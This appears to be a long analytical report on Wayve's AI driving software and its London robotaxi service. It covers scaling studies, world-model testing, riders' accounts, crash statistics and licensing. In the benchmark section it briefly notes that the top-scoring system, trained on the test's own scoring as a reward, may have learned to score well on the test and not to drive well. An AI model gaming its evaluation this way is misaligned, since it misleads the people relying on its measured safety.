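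In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger range, from 70,000 to 70 million video frames. They also tested whether a network learns more from the same recordings if it has to predict camera images as well as the driver's path. Predicting images gives the network far more to learn from in each recording, because a path of six points contains only 12 numbers, while a small image of 256 by 144 pixels contains about 110,000 colour values.

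The test compared planned paths with those recorded in 100 difficult scenes. The figures below are the average distance between the two over three seconds, so lower is better.

| Network | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, paths only | 2.59 m | 1.75 m | 1.26 m |
| Large network, paths only | 2.85 m | 1.54 m | 1.48 m |
| Same large network, paths and images | 2.75 m | 1.60 m | 1.06 m |

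All three improved with more data. For the large network in the table, predicting images made little difference until the dataset was very big, when it cut the error by 29 percent. For another large network, it cut the error by only 4 percent at 70 million frames, though the measured collision rate fell by 16 percent. Three of the four networks that Li and colleagues trained on paths alone kept improving, although they wrote that such networks stop improving early.

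Further improvements also required much more data. The first tenfold increase in data cut the best network's error by 42 percent, while the next hundredfold increase cut it by 34 percent. At that second rate, halving the remaining error would take about 2,000 times as much data. This is a rough estimate from two points, and a better design could change it, but it suggests that recording more ordinary traffic may not be enough.

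Extra data can even make a network worse. In another part of the study, the researchers trained networks first on a large collection of ordinary driving and then on a smaller set of harder manoeuvres. Some of the networks trained on paths alone did worse than if they had skipped the first stage, apparently because it had fitted them too closely to ordinary driving. The networks that also predicted images improved. If Wayve's base model learns by predicting video, according to the unofficial account of its training, this result counts in its favour.

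The test was open-loop, so it did not measure how the networks would drive. An error of 1.06 metres might mean that the car was well off its line, or in the right lane but a fifth of a second late.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) is better designed to answer this question. The researchers trained an end-to-end network on amounts of driving ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours. They compared the paths it produced with recordings, then let it drive in a simulator, where a conventional program turned the paths into steering and braking. Wayve proposed a similar division of work in 2021. But even 8,192 hours is a tiny fraction of the millions of hours that Fortune attributed to Wayve, so any trend would have to continue far beyond the study's range to apply to the London cars.

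### Rare events

Most driving is uneventful, so even a large dataset can contain very few of the situations that matter most. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving for events such as a cyclist losing control, furniture in the road or an emergency vehicle blocking the way. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and staff kept about 30 percent of those, or about one mile in every 3,100 searched. At that rate, a car that covers 100 miles a day would encounter about one such mile a month.

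Waymo released 4,021 clips of these events, each 20 seconds long. For the clips it used in testing, trained raters chose three possible paths and scored them from 0 to 10 for safety, legality, reaction time and efficiency. A network that plans a path close enough to a rated one gets that path's score. At normal city speeds, this means being within about a metre to either side and four metres ahead or behind after three seconds.

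Scoring plans against the raters' paths is fairer than comparing every plan with one human driver, because two different paths can both get high scores. The results also confirm that distance from the recorded drive is a poor guide to a plan's quality. Among 19 entries to a public competition, one with some of the smallest distance errors got one of the lower scores against the raters' paths, while another with large errors finished near the top.

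The scores look better than they are because the lowest possible score is 4. In one example, a network turned right where all the rated paths turned left, and it still received a 4. The systems that Xu and colleagues described in detail scored between about 7.5 and 8.0. The highest-scoring system was trained with the same scoring method as its reward, so it may partly have learned to score well on the test rather than to drive well.

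Training on the rare clips helped slightly, raising one network's score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras brought it to 7.30, and having the network generate several paths before one is chosen brought it to 7.39. The test is also open-loop, and its recordings come from the United States, so it contains no British roundabouts or zebra crossings.

There is other evidence that the choice of data matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios improved driving networks more than adding the same kind of data at random. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, propose a formula for choosing which scenes to train on. In simplified form, the value of a scene $s$ is

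$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)$$

$R$ is how dangerous the scene is, $U$ is the network's uncertainty about it, and $D$ is how different it is from the existing training data. The three weights $w$ set how much each counts. The first recording of a flooded road would score highly on all three. After the network has learned to handle floods, its uncertainty falls, so another flood recording scores lower.

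Wayve follows the same logic when it searches its recordings for situations the current model handles badly. But a network can be highly confident in a wrong prediction. If it classifies deep water as wet tarmac with high confidence, $U$ will be low and the formula may rank the flood below a scene that matters less.

### Testing inside generated video

Some scenes, such as a child running out in front of a car, are too dangerous to stage on a road, so Wayve generates them with a family of world models called GAIA.

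GAIA-1, from 2023, works much like a language model. It converts video into tokens, which are entries from a fixed visual vocabulary, and combines them with tokens for the car's actions and for written instructions. It then repeatedly predicts the next token, and a second network turns the predicted tokens into video.

GAIA-2, which followed in 2025, uses a method called diffusion. In training, a network learns to remove random noise that has been added to recorded video. To generate new video, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by conditions such as "rain at night" or the position of a cyclist. It can produce matching views from several cameras, which matters for a car with six cameras.

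Wayve presented GAIA-3 at the end of 2025, mainly as a tool for testing. Engineers can use it to regenerate a recorded drive with the car on a different path, such as one that drifts towards oncoming traffic, while the rest of the scene stays the same.

In a closed-loop test of this kind, the world model generates camera images and the driving network plans a path from them. The world model then generates the images the car would record if it followed that path, and the cycle repeats. For a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped bus, engineers could test a hundred versions with different distances, speeds and lighting to find the conditions in which the car starts to fail.

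For this to work, the generated video has to respond correctly to what the car does. Li and colleagues showed a simple case with their own network. The car kept its speed in the original recording, but when they instructed the network to generate what would happen if the car slowed down, the scenery moved past more slowly. Making other road users respond correctly is harder. If a car drifts across the centre line, a real oncoming driver will brake or swerve. In a simulation that replays the rest of the scene exactly as recorded, that driver will carry on, and the test may show a crash that would not have happened.

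The driving network and the world model may also share the same gaps. If Wayve's recordings contain hardly any handcycles, the driving network may not recognise one, and the world model may not generate a realistic one to test the network with. Accidents are also rare in recordings, so the world model has the least data on the scenes where it is most useful.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics and car company, reports that a driving network had fewer collisions and completed more scenes after training inside a world model. But the test scenes were also built with simulation, so some of the improvement could have come from the network learning quirks of the simulator. It is impossible to know how much without a road test.

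Wayve's published comparisons between simulation and the road are old, and their results are mixed. In 2018, settings the researchers had tuned in a simulator also worked on the real car. But the simulation results were misleading about the network's design, because compressing the camera images made little difference in simulation but a large difference on the real road. In 2019, Hawke and colleagues found that their single-camera network drove significantly better in the company's simulator than on real streets.

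Those were conventional simulators with computer-game graphics, so the results are weak evidence about GAIA, which learns from real video and should look much more like it. But even a generated street that a person would mistake for a real one could make the network brake half a second earlier than it would on the real street. Xu and colleagues, in their survey of training methods, warn that simulated data, including data from world models, needs careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic.

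Wayve could test GAIA by recreating past drives by its cars. It could choose, for example, 500 trips in which the safety driver intervened and 500 similar trips without an intervention, then have the software drive them again in GAIA. If the software failed in most of the first group and few of the second, that would be good evidence that the simulation matches the road. Wayve could also check whether new releases that do better in GAIA later need fewer interventions on the road. No outside group appears to have published such a comparison. Even a good result would cover only the kinds of trouble that Wayve's cars have already met, and there are no real recordings to compare with the worst scenes GAIA can generate.

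## What riders and onlookers saw in London

Riders' accounts describe Wayve's real software in real London traffic, which no simulator reproduces exactly. Bill Gates rode in one of its cars in 2023 and called it "surreal", according to Fortune. Two years later Kendall accompanied the businessman Richard Branson to a hotel party in another, according to Branson's *Look ma, no hands! Testing Wayve's autonomous driving cars in London* (2025). Journalists and politicians have given more useful accounts of how the car drove, but almost all of them were guests on demonstration rides. The two fullest London accounts date from about ten months before the public service opened. Wayve updates its base model roughly every month, so those riders tried much older software.

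### The rides

*I rode in one of the UK's first self-driving cars*, Hart's article for The Verge, describes a trip in autumn 2025 that began and ended at Wayve's compound in north London. A shrill buzzer sounded when the software took control and again when the safety driver took it back at the end. Hart also kept glancing at the driver's hands, so his report that nobody intervened on the way is fairly reliable.

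Autocar's writer spent nearly an hour in a Wayve Mustang in north London at around the same time, and the safety driver never touched the wheel or pedals. Members of the London Assembly's Transport Committee took a 15-minute ride in Islington, according to *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026) in PHTM, a newspaper for the taxi and minicab trade.

On 1 September 2026, two days before the service opened, a Wayve car drove past Westminster Abbey, the Houses of Parliament and Big Ben. The New York Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times, described the driver keeping his hands on his lap at every turn and through pedestrian crossings and roadworks. On the news agency AFP's demonstration ride near Big Ben the same day, the safety driver briefly took over. An Associated Press photograph in Newsday (2026), also from that day, shows a driver with his hands ready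 to intervene. These reports could give readers quite different ideas of how much the driver had to do.

CBS News filmed its reporter Leigh Kiniry trying out one of the cars. Bloomberg interviewed Kendall on television that week, according to AInauten's *Wayve, Uber Bring Robotaxi Rides to London*.

| Ride | Date | Place | Length | Did the safety driver take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Autumn 2025 | North London | Not stated | No |
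| Autocar | Autumn 2025 | North London | Nearly an hour | No |
| London Assembly members | Reported in June 2026 | Islington | 15 minutes | Not stated |
| The New York Times | 1 September 2026 | Westminster | Not stated | None described |
| AFP | 1 September 2026 | Near Big Ben | Not stated | Yes, briefly |

Hart, Autocar and The New York Times did not mention rain or fog on their rides, and none of them said who chose the route. Wayve presumably chose Hart's route, since it started and finished at the company's gates.

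### Pedestrians and cyclists

The most alarming moment on Hart's ride came when a blind man with a cane edged out from between two parked cars. The Wayve car slowed and moved over before Hart could react. Hart asked Wayve whether the scene had been staged, and the company said it had not. The incident is good evidence that the software can respond to a person who comes out from behind an obstacle. It doesn't show that the software recognised the man as blind, which could matter because he couldn't be expected to see the car and step back. The car also slowed for food couriers who cut in on electric bikes, and it coped with a person on crutches who veered into the street.

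On another ride, a Wayve car stopped for a woman who was strolling about 10 yards away, and Auto Trader's writer credited the software with working out that she meant to cross. The writer may be right, but a passenger can only guess why the car stopped, and a car that stopped for everybody near the kerb would have done the same.

Dickmann's ride near Stuttgart in December 2025 included a similar case. A family was stepping onto a zebra crossing, and the Wayve car slowed in step with the vehicle ahead before the crossing was fully in view. Dickmann took this as a sign that the car had anticipated the need to give way. That may be right, but a network that had only learned to follow the vehicle in front would have done the same. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a case where the vehicle in front failed to stop, which nobody would stage on a demonstration ride.

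Riders disagreed more about how the cars behaved around cyclists. Beside Pentonville Prison in Islington, Hart's car drove slowly behind a bicycle that he was sure even he, after 15 years without driving, could have overtaken safely. Caroline Russell, who chairs the Assembly's committee, also rode in Islington and praised the technology for keeping a safe distance from cyclists, PHTM reported.

Hart and Russell may have been describing the same habit. Waiting behind a cyclist delays a passenger only briefly, since 200 metres takes about 22 seconds longer at 10 miles per hour than at 20. Passengers also can't easily judge from their seats whether the car has room to leave the 1.5 metres that the Highway Code recommends. Russell's praise deserves some weight because she had no obvious reason to flatter the company and worried that robotaxis would put drivers out of work and add to congestion.

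### Junctions, narrow streets and roadworks

About 40 minutes into Autocar's ride, the car had to turn right into a busy street with no signal to stop other traffic. In Britain, a driver making this turn from a side road must cross traffic from the right and join traffic from the left. A parked black cab blocked the view to the left. The car crept out until it found a gap, then joined the flow "without drama".

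Creeping out is the difficult part, because the car has to move far enough forward to see past the cab without putting its bonnet in the path of traffic from the right. Wayve's software did this at least once, in impatient traffic that was "not giving an inch". Autocar didn't say how big the gap was or whether anybody had to brake, so it is hard to tell whether the turn was skilful or pushy.

Hart's car drove between parked cars and delivery vehicles without trouble. But neither Hart nor Autocar described meeting an oncoming car on a London street where one of them had to reverse to let the other pass. The closest case in these accounts was in Leonberg, where Dickmann's car met a van and the two had just enough room to pass.

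Hart's car and the one in Westminster both got through roadworks unaided. A Wayve car in Detroit did less well when Tech Brew (2025) took a demonstration ride in September 2025. It stopped at an intersection while a construction worker across the street gestured at it, trying to coordinate what it should do. The safety driver gestured back, took the controls and drove on. The London accounts contain evidence that the system can steer around barriers, but not that it can understand a person's gestures.

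The safety driver in Detroit also answered the worker, which would not be included in a count of interventions. In London, a policeman raised a hand in thanks after Hart's car left him room to turn into a petrol station, and Hart wondered whether the thanks were meant for the safety driver. If other road users look to the person at the wheel for a nod or a wave, some of these encounters may go less smoothly when the seat is empty, even with the same software.

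### Was the car too cautious?

Hart called the ride "a little timid" and compared it to being driven by his sister just after she got her licence. He found it less calm than a Waymo he had taken in San Francisco that summer. Russell found hers smooth and "really quite dull". Dickmann called his "defensive but not timid" and said the car cornered fluidly and kept steadily to its lane at 120 kilometres per hour on the motorway.

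The software may have improved in the months between Hart's ride and Russell's. The two riders also took different routes and judged the car by different standards. Hart compared it with London's impatient, confident drivers, while Russell wanted it to keep to the speed limit, which many of those drivers don't do. Nobody has published an account of riding with both versions on the same streets.

Hart wrote that he later learned the hesitation was "a feature, not a bug" and linked it to Wayve's humanlike way of driving. This explanation is puzzling because a network that closely copied London drivers should have overtaken the cyclist, as Hart thought any Londoner would have. Wayve may have trained the network to drive more carefully than the people it learned from, or the network's estimate of whether the gap was big enough may have been uncertain.

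Deliberate caution and poor judgment of gaps would look the same from the back seat, but they have different implications for driverless service. If Wayve chose the caution, it can adjust the setting, and passengers will get used to the car's driving. If the car was hesitating because it couldn't judge gaps well, it may wait too long at one gap and pull into another that is too small.

A relaxed safety driver is also easy to misread. Hands resting on a lap probably reflect confidence in the software, but they can delay the driver's response. If the driver needs an extra half second to reach the wheel at 20 miles per hour, the car will travel another 4.5 metres before they steer.

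### How little a clean ride proves

If all these rides were equally long, a car that needed the safety driver to take over on one ride in four would have a 42 percent chance of completing three rides without a takeover, compared with 97 percent for a car that needed one on only one ride in a hundred. The three rides without a takeover that Hart, Autocar and The New York Times described are therefore only 2.3 times as likely with the second car as with the first.

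Adding AFP's ride reverses the result. The chance of exactly one takeover in four rides is 42 percent for the worse car and about 4 percent for the better one, so that outcome is about 11 times as likely with the worse car. Neither calculation is a reliable estimate of Wayve's intervention rate. They show how much the result depends on whether a journalist mentions a takeover. Hart was listening for a buzzer, but a reporter interviewing Kendall in the back seat could easily miss a tap on the brake.

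Riders on short trips also miss most rare problems. A problem that occurs once in 40 hours of driving has less than a 1% chance of appearing during a 15-minute trip around Islington.

Both Hart and the Assembly members rode through Islington, which is next to the redeveloped railway land at King's Cross, about 15 minutes from Wayve's headquarters. Wayve's cars have probably driven these streets more often than almost any others, so a good ride there is weak evidence of how they would drive in Croydon or Barking.

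A company that invites a guest can also choose the hour, the safety driver and the software version, and it can postpone the ride if the car has been driving badly that morning. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Wayve did so. Uber's customers choose their own destinations and times, so their trips should be more representative. These riders are still partly self-selected, because anyone matched with a Wayve car can switch to an ordinary one before it arrives, and nervous people presumably do so more often.

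### The standoff near Tower Bridge

The worst performance anyone has described involved cars whose operator is unknown. Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, told The New York Times at the start of September that he had come across a traffic jam near Tower Bridge two weeks earlier. He said it began when two autonomous vehicles came face to face on a one-lane road, and neither could get out until the safety drivers took over.

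The Irish Times' version of the report doesn't name the operators, and no second witness seems to have come forward. Wayve, Waymo and Baidu were all testing in London that summer, and the two cars could have belonged to the same company or to different ones. There is no good reason to attribute the incident to Wayve. It also happened before Uber's service opened, so it can't have involved a paying Uber passenger.

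Farrelly has a commercial interest in robotaxis failing, although he said he wasn't very worried about his job. A more important weakness in his account is that he arrived after the jam had formed, so he may have inferred the cause or heard it from somebody else. He also couldn't know whether the software was stuck. The safety drivers might have taken over because other drivers were sounding their horns, even though one of the cars would have reversed on its own a minute later.

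Still, the story is plausible, because two cars that both give way can block each other. If both run software that waits five seconds for the other vehicle to move and then edges forward, they will edge forward together, detect each other moving and stop again. Human drivers usually break the tie because one of them flashes the headlights or is less patient. Software could break it by waiting for a random time or by making the car nearest a gap reverse. A fleet of 15 cars spread across London will rarely face this problem, but it would become more common if several companies put hundreds of cars on the same streets.

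If Farrelly was right about what happened, at least one autonomous system then being tested in London could get stuck in this way. Finding out how often would require counting all the times such cars met on narrow streets and got past each other without help, which a cab driver has no reason to notice.

### Since the launch

No report of a collision involving the Uber and Wayve service seems to have appeared between the launch and early December 2026. The press also does not seem to have published any complaints from passengers, or even detailed accounts by ordinary customers.

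The lack of published complaints is weak evidence about comfort or minor mistakes. If each of the 15 cars made only five trips a day, the service would have completed about 7,000 trips by early December. Some passengers must have had a jerky stop, a bad drop-off or a very pleasant ride, but hardly any of these experiences have become public. Passengers with a complaint would probably send it to Uber through the app. The lack of complaints is better evidence that there has been no serious injury, since journalists were watching the service closely and would probably have heard about one.

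The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents and hazards involving AI. Its entry *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London* (OECD, 2026) concerns TfL's licensing decision in August. The OECD included the decision because a car driven by AI "could plausibly lead to harm", but the entry describes no actual harm. Counting the monitor's entries without reading them could therefore overstate the number of accidents.

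Late on 27 June 2026, a Waymo car was leaving a queue on the Old Kent Road in south London to turn right when it and an oncoming motorbike collided. Gautam Kambhampati posted a photograph online. O'Malley (2026) writes in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* that many people treated it as conclusive proof that autonomous vehicles were dangerous. But a photograph taken after a crash can't show how fast the motorbike was going or whether the car had time to stop. It also can't show whether the software was driving, because Waymo was testing with a person at the wheel that month.

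## What the mileage can prove about safety

Uber's Wayve cars seem to have gone from September to early December 2026 without a reported collision. Even a careless driver can go three months without hitting anything, so how reassuring this is depends on how far the cars drove.

### From miles to a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. A fleet that has 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a rate of two per million miles, though by chance it could easily have had 15 crashes or 25. If the fleet has no crashes, its measured rate is zero, but the true rate can't be zero for any car that shares the road with other drivers.

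Statisticians deal with this using the *rule of three*. If a fleet's true rate is $r$ crashes per mile and the crashes happen independently, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A fleet with a rate above $3/n$ would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean record, so $3/n$ is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

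If each of the 15 London cars drove 100 miles every day, or about 20 five-mile trips, the fleet would cover 547,500 miles in a year. A year without a crash would show only that the crash rate was probably below one per 182,500 miles. By early December the fleet would have covered about 140,000 miles, and no crashes by then would show only that the rate was probably below one per 46,500 miles.

### How far British drivers go between injuries

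Collisions on Britain's roads killed or injured 127,883 people in 2025, of whom 1,538 died, according to official figures reported by the transport research company TRL (2026). Vehicles drove 342.6 billion miles that year, according to *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025*. Dividing the miles by each of these casualty counts gives the figures for human drivers below. The other columns show the results of applying the rule of three to a fleet of 15 cars that has no such casualties.

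| Outcome | Vehicle miles per person | Clean miles needed to match | Years for the London fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 223 million | 668 million | 1,220 |
| Killed or seriously injured | 11.5 million | 34 million | 63 |
| Killed or injured at all | 2.7 million | 8 million | 15 |

At the average British rate, drivers would have about a 95 percent chance of injuring nobody over 140,000 miles. The London fleet's injury-free record so far is therefore what we would expect from ordinary drivers, and it would also be likely for drivers who injured people several times as often.

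These human rates are rough because they count people rather than crashes, cover motorways and country lanes as well as city streets, and leave out injuries that nobody reported to the police. They also understate how often each driver crashes. Waymo explains on its safety website that if two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average. If that also holds for fatal crashes in Britain, the fleet would need about 370 million miles without a fatal crash instead of 668 million, which would still take nearly 700 years.

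A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5 percent chance of covering 8 million miles without an injury. It would have to be more than four times as safe to have a 50 percent chance. A single injury would raise the distance needed from 8 million to nearly 13 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) argued in *Driving to safety* that test driving alone cannot establish the safety of autonomous vehicles. They calculated that it could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The distances are so large because small improvements are hard to detect. A fleet that killed 20 percent fewer people per mile than British drivers do would have to drive about 16 billion miles before the difference was clear. Over that distance, it would cause 56 deaths, compared with 70 for British drivers.

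Wayve's monthly updates make safety harder to prove from mileage, since the London fleet would drive only about 46,000 miles between updates. Pooling results from many versions gives a larger sample, but a good average could hide one bad version.

Measuring how often more common events happen takes much less driving. In a study of four American urban areas, described below, human drivers had one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles. The London fleet could drive three times that distance in about 16 months, which could provide useful evidence about ordinary collisions if nobody were at the wheel.

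### What a safety driver does to the numbers

A safety driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have had alone, so even 668 million clean miles in Wayve's current service would show only that the software and driver were safe together.

Waymo has estimated how large this effect can be. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with trained drivers at the wheel, along with 65,000 driverless miles. Each time a driver took over, Waymo later ran the car's software on the recorded sensor data to simulate what the car would have done otherwise. If the simulated car's path overlapped with someone else's, another model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved.

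The cars had 18 real contacts with other road users, and the simulations added 29 more. Counting only the real contacts would have missed over 60 percent of the total and given the wrong idea of what kinds of crash to expect. Fourteen of the 18 real contacts were rear-end collisions and only one was an angled collision, the kind that happens when vehicles cross or turn into each other's paths. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 14 were angled and two were rear-end. A safety driver can brake for a car that pulls out ahead but can do little about one approaching from behind.

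Nearly every event involved a mistake by another road user, so the simulated contacts were not all the software's fault. The number of simulated contacts also depends on Waymo's model of human reactions. If the simulated drivers had braked half a second later, some near misses would have become collisions.

Counting interventions doesn't solve the problem, because most of them don't prevent a contact. Schwall and colleagues found that more than 99.9 percent of takeovers, including routine ones, would have involved no contact even if the human hadn't taken over. The 29 simulated contacts therefore imply at least 29,000 takeovers, or an average of at least one every 210 miles.

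The intervention rate also depends on the safety driver. Suppose a Wayve car is approaching a cyclist and will start braking in one second. A nervous driver takes over now, which counts as an intervention, while a relaxed one waits and never needs to. A company could improve its rate by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make the rides more dangerous.

The most useful data Wayve could publish for London would be the number of miles driven, every collision, and simulations of what the car would have done without each takeover. Wayve already uses its GAIA models to rerun recorded drives, so it may have much of what it needs for these simulations.

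### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's record avoids the problem of the safety driver because it includes miles driven without one. Companies in the United States have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal regulator, NHTSA, but not mileage. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers.

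Waymo's main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with human crashes from police records, matched by vehicle type, road type and location, and sorts them into 11 crash types. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a later comparison of automated and human crashes, reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

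By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it analyses. It compares its crashes there with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
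| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while the benchmark predicts 58. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against a predicted 93, and nine that injured cyclists, against a predicted 65. The percentage reduction was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes instead of 169, which is unsurprising because even good software can't stop other drivers from hitting the car from behind.

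The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS. The three researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles. American operators had been reporting even trivial scrapes, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, and at least two of the three had to agree. They put doubtful cases in a "maybe" category and counted them against the companies.

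Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

The result for cyclists was much less certain. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent above the human rate, but the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's newer figures on cyclists are far better and cover over five times the distance, though they count only crashes with injuries. An independent study of cyclist crashes using the longer record would be valuable for London.

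### The dispute over the comparison

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and their San Francisco area included Oakland and other nearby places. Waymo's rate probably better reflects the streets its cars use, but it relies on more assumptions.

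Waymo corrects for unreported injuries by assuming that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes. Removing this correction alone would lower its overall reduction from 82 percent to about 74 percent. In September Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. Without the correction, that number would be about 510. The data strongly support a large reduction, but "at least 841" is too precise.

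Even with the lower benchmark that Teoh and colleagues used, Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was 76 percent below the human rate. Its rate for all police-reportable crashes there was only 35 percent lower. In Austin it was about the same as the human rate, but that result is based on two Waymo crashes.

Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't by itself make a car safe. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that actually takes place, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober drivers or taxi drivers. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, but it is less useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober minicab driver.

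Human drivers also use older cars, but that can't explain most of the difference. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for people driving newer cars. Waymo had 90 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than those drivers.

Road types are harder to match. Waymo's analysis and that of Teoh and colleagues both exclude motorways. On the remaining roads, 48 percent of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. Waymo's cars may do more of their driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for location but not for time of day, and researchers can't fully adjust for speed limits using the public mileage data.

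Empty robotaxis also make the injury figures look better, since fewer people can be hurt when a car is empty. About half of Waymo's cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang estimated this effect across all driverless operators. In crashes serious enough to compare, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, against 66 percent of those involving human-driven vehicles. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap.

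Waymo's reply is convincing on this point. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. Empty cars may therefore exaggerate the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the fall in serious collisions.

Waymo employees wrote the company's main study, and Waymo supplies the mileage. But Waymo has published its data, and the crash reports go to a regulator that can investigate them. Even if Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10 percent, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82 to about 80 percent.

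The crash descriptions are weaker evidence because the operators write them. Jang used an AI model to classify which vehicle had struck the other, based on these accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified the crash that way in only seven. Teoh and colleagues read the same kind of account, so similar wording could have influenced some of their judgments about who hit whom. This problem matters less for injuries and airbags, which companies must report separately.

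A large difference in injury rates can show up clearly in a small share of a country's traffic, just as a pollster doesn't need to interview half the population. For injuries, it is no longer persuasive to argue that autonomous vehicles haven't driven far enough for anyone to assess their safety. London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) lists this as an argument some sceptics make.

The sceptics are right that Waymo's mileage does not yet prove its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, and Waymo agrees. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues had one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, so Waymo would need to have had no more than one to show a clear improvement. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately on its safety website.

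### Why the record doesn't transfer

Waymo has shown that a driverless car can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. This makes it more plausible that Wayve could do the same, but it doesn't show that Wayve has. Wayve's software, sensors, maps and backup systems are different from Waymo's, and any of these differences could affect the crash rate.

Cruise's record is a warning against assuming that Waymo's safety results apply to Wayve. Cruise, which General Motors owned, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. Like Waymo, it used lidar and detailed maps, so its system was more like Waymo's than Wayve's is. Yet its driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). In October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had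 knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless operations that month.

Waymo's percentages don't transfer directly to London either. On its London page, Waymo advertises 82 percent fewer injury crashes than a human driver and says the figure comes from American cities. The percentage depends at least as much on the local drivers as on Waymo. Across the five areas, Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

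Waymo's American crash rate can't be compared directly with Britain's published casualty rate, because the first counts injury crashes and the second counts people killed or injured. Waymo's cars average 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in America, and British roads had 0.37 deaths and injuries per million vehicle miles in 2025. If Waymo had the same crash rate in London, these unadjusted figures would make it look almost twice as dangerous as British drivers. If each British injury crash hurts 1.3 people and involves 1.8 vehicles, and if police miss 32 percent of these crashes, the comparable British figure is about 0.76, which would make Waymo look slightly safer. The comparable figure for London is probably higher still, because crowded cities tend to have more crashes per mile than the country as a whole.

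A fair safety test of either company in London would need to compare its robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets, counting crashes the same way for both. It should also include a separate crash rate for licensed minicab drivers, since they are the people these cars would replace.

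## What the licences and safety assessments establish

Transport for London (TfL) didn't need a crash comparison of this kind before it licensed Wayve's cars, because a private hire licence is meant for a car with a human driver. Britain has a separate permit for driverless taxis, and officials must assess the software before granting one. By mid-October 2026, no company had formally applied for this permit in London.

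### Three licences for a car with a driver

TfL licenses the operator, the driver and the vehicle separately, and a trip is legal only if all three licences are valid. People in the minicab trade call this the "triple lock". Uber, as the operator, must keep booking records and send only licensed drivers and cars. The safety driver must pass criminal-record and medical checks. The car must be safe, comfortable, properly insured, in good mechanical condition, and suitable in type, size and design.

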